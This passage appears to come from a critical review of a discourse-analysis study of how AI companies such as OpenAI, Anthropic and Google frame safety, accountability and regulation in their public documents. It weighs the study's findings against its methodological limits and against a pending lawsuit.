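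They used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading focused on how a text presents power and responsibility. Two of them developed a set of codes by reading samples of the documents, and one then applied the codes to all 75. They looked at what the companies said and left out, whom the companies presented as responsible, and which comparisons they used.

De and colleagues found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with governments, users and civil society, but rarely made clear who would answer for actual harm. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a duty that no particular injured person can easily enforce. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments to be cautious about liability for AI and to change the general law only after thorough research had shown that existing law had failed.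 The companies also compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, and the researchers think this makes the companies look like the natural stewards of a dangerous technology.

The finding that documents explain accountability only vaguely is the most solid, because "accountability" was one of the search terms and the sample should have favoured documents that explained it. The finding also fits companies' formal commitments. Silva and Oduro note that most frontier safety frameworks have no threshold for discriminatory harm. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, and under NVIDIA's framework an ethics committee reviews cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale".

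The documents give less support to the idea that companies talk about catastrophe to avoid mentioning present harms. Google listed amplifying bias among its risks, and the companies discussed misinformation and toxic output as well as biological weapons. They were more willing to name ordinary harms than to say who would pay for them.

Close reading cannot establish why anyone wrote these documents. Anthropic argued for "surgical" rules on the grounds that burdensome or illogical ones would discredit the regulation needed to prevent catastrophes. A company could have written that because it sincerely feared catastrophe or because it mainly wanted fewer rules. De and colleagues also tend to interpret evidence on both sides in the same way. Google conceded that for some uses of AI it would be "undemocratic" to let companies alone set the standards, and the researchers interpret this as a way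 of strengthening Google's authority over everything else. They may be right, but if resisting outside control and accepting it both count as asserting authority, no company statement could be evidence against their theory.

The study also doesn't compare the documents with those of other industries. Car makers and drug companies probably describe safety as a shared responsibility too, and a similar study of their websites could show whether AI companies are unusual. De and colleagues say that their reading is interpretive and does not generalise, that they saw no internal documents, and that surveys or experiments could test how audiences respond. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's might show people a company's safety pledge and then ask whether they still wanted a law. If support for the law fell, the language would have served the company's interests even if the pledge was sincere.

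A court case is more likely to reveal motive. Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT. If the case reaches discovery, emails between the people who wrote the safety pages and those who set the release dates could show whether the company believed what it published.
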